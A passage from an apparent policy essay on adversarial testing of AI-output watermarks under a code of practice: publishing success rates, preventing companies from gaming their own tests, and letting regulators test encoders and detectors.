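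Companies also worry that publishing test results helps attackers. That is a good reason to withhold programs, settings and unrepaired faults, but a much weaker reason to withhold a success rate. If a company reports that specialists removed 12 per cent of watermarks in four weeks, an attacker learns that removal is sometimes possible, which she probably assumed already, while a newsroom learns how much weight to give a missing watermark. Fernhill publishes its pass marks, its results, the access each team had and the amount it spent, but not how the attacks worked.

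The objection that testing may turn into paperwork is harder to answer. A company that chooses its own attacks and benchmarks can choose ones on which its watermark will do well. It can also hire testers who have a reason to go easy on the watermark because they want to be hired again. The code asks for only a high-level description of the compliance process, which a company can write without testing its watermark against strong attacks.

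A company can take some simple steps to make its adaptive tests harder to game. It can give its pass marks to an outsider before testing begins and pay testers a bonus each time they break the watermark. It can also check that testers are trying by including a deliberately weakened watermark in the tests without telling them which one it is.

Regulators can also test a watermark themselves. Under the code, a signatory must give regulators access to its encoder and detector if they make a reasoned request. An authority that doubts a company's results could then hire its own attackers and give them a month to try to defeat the watermark.
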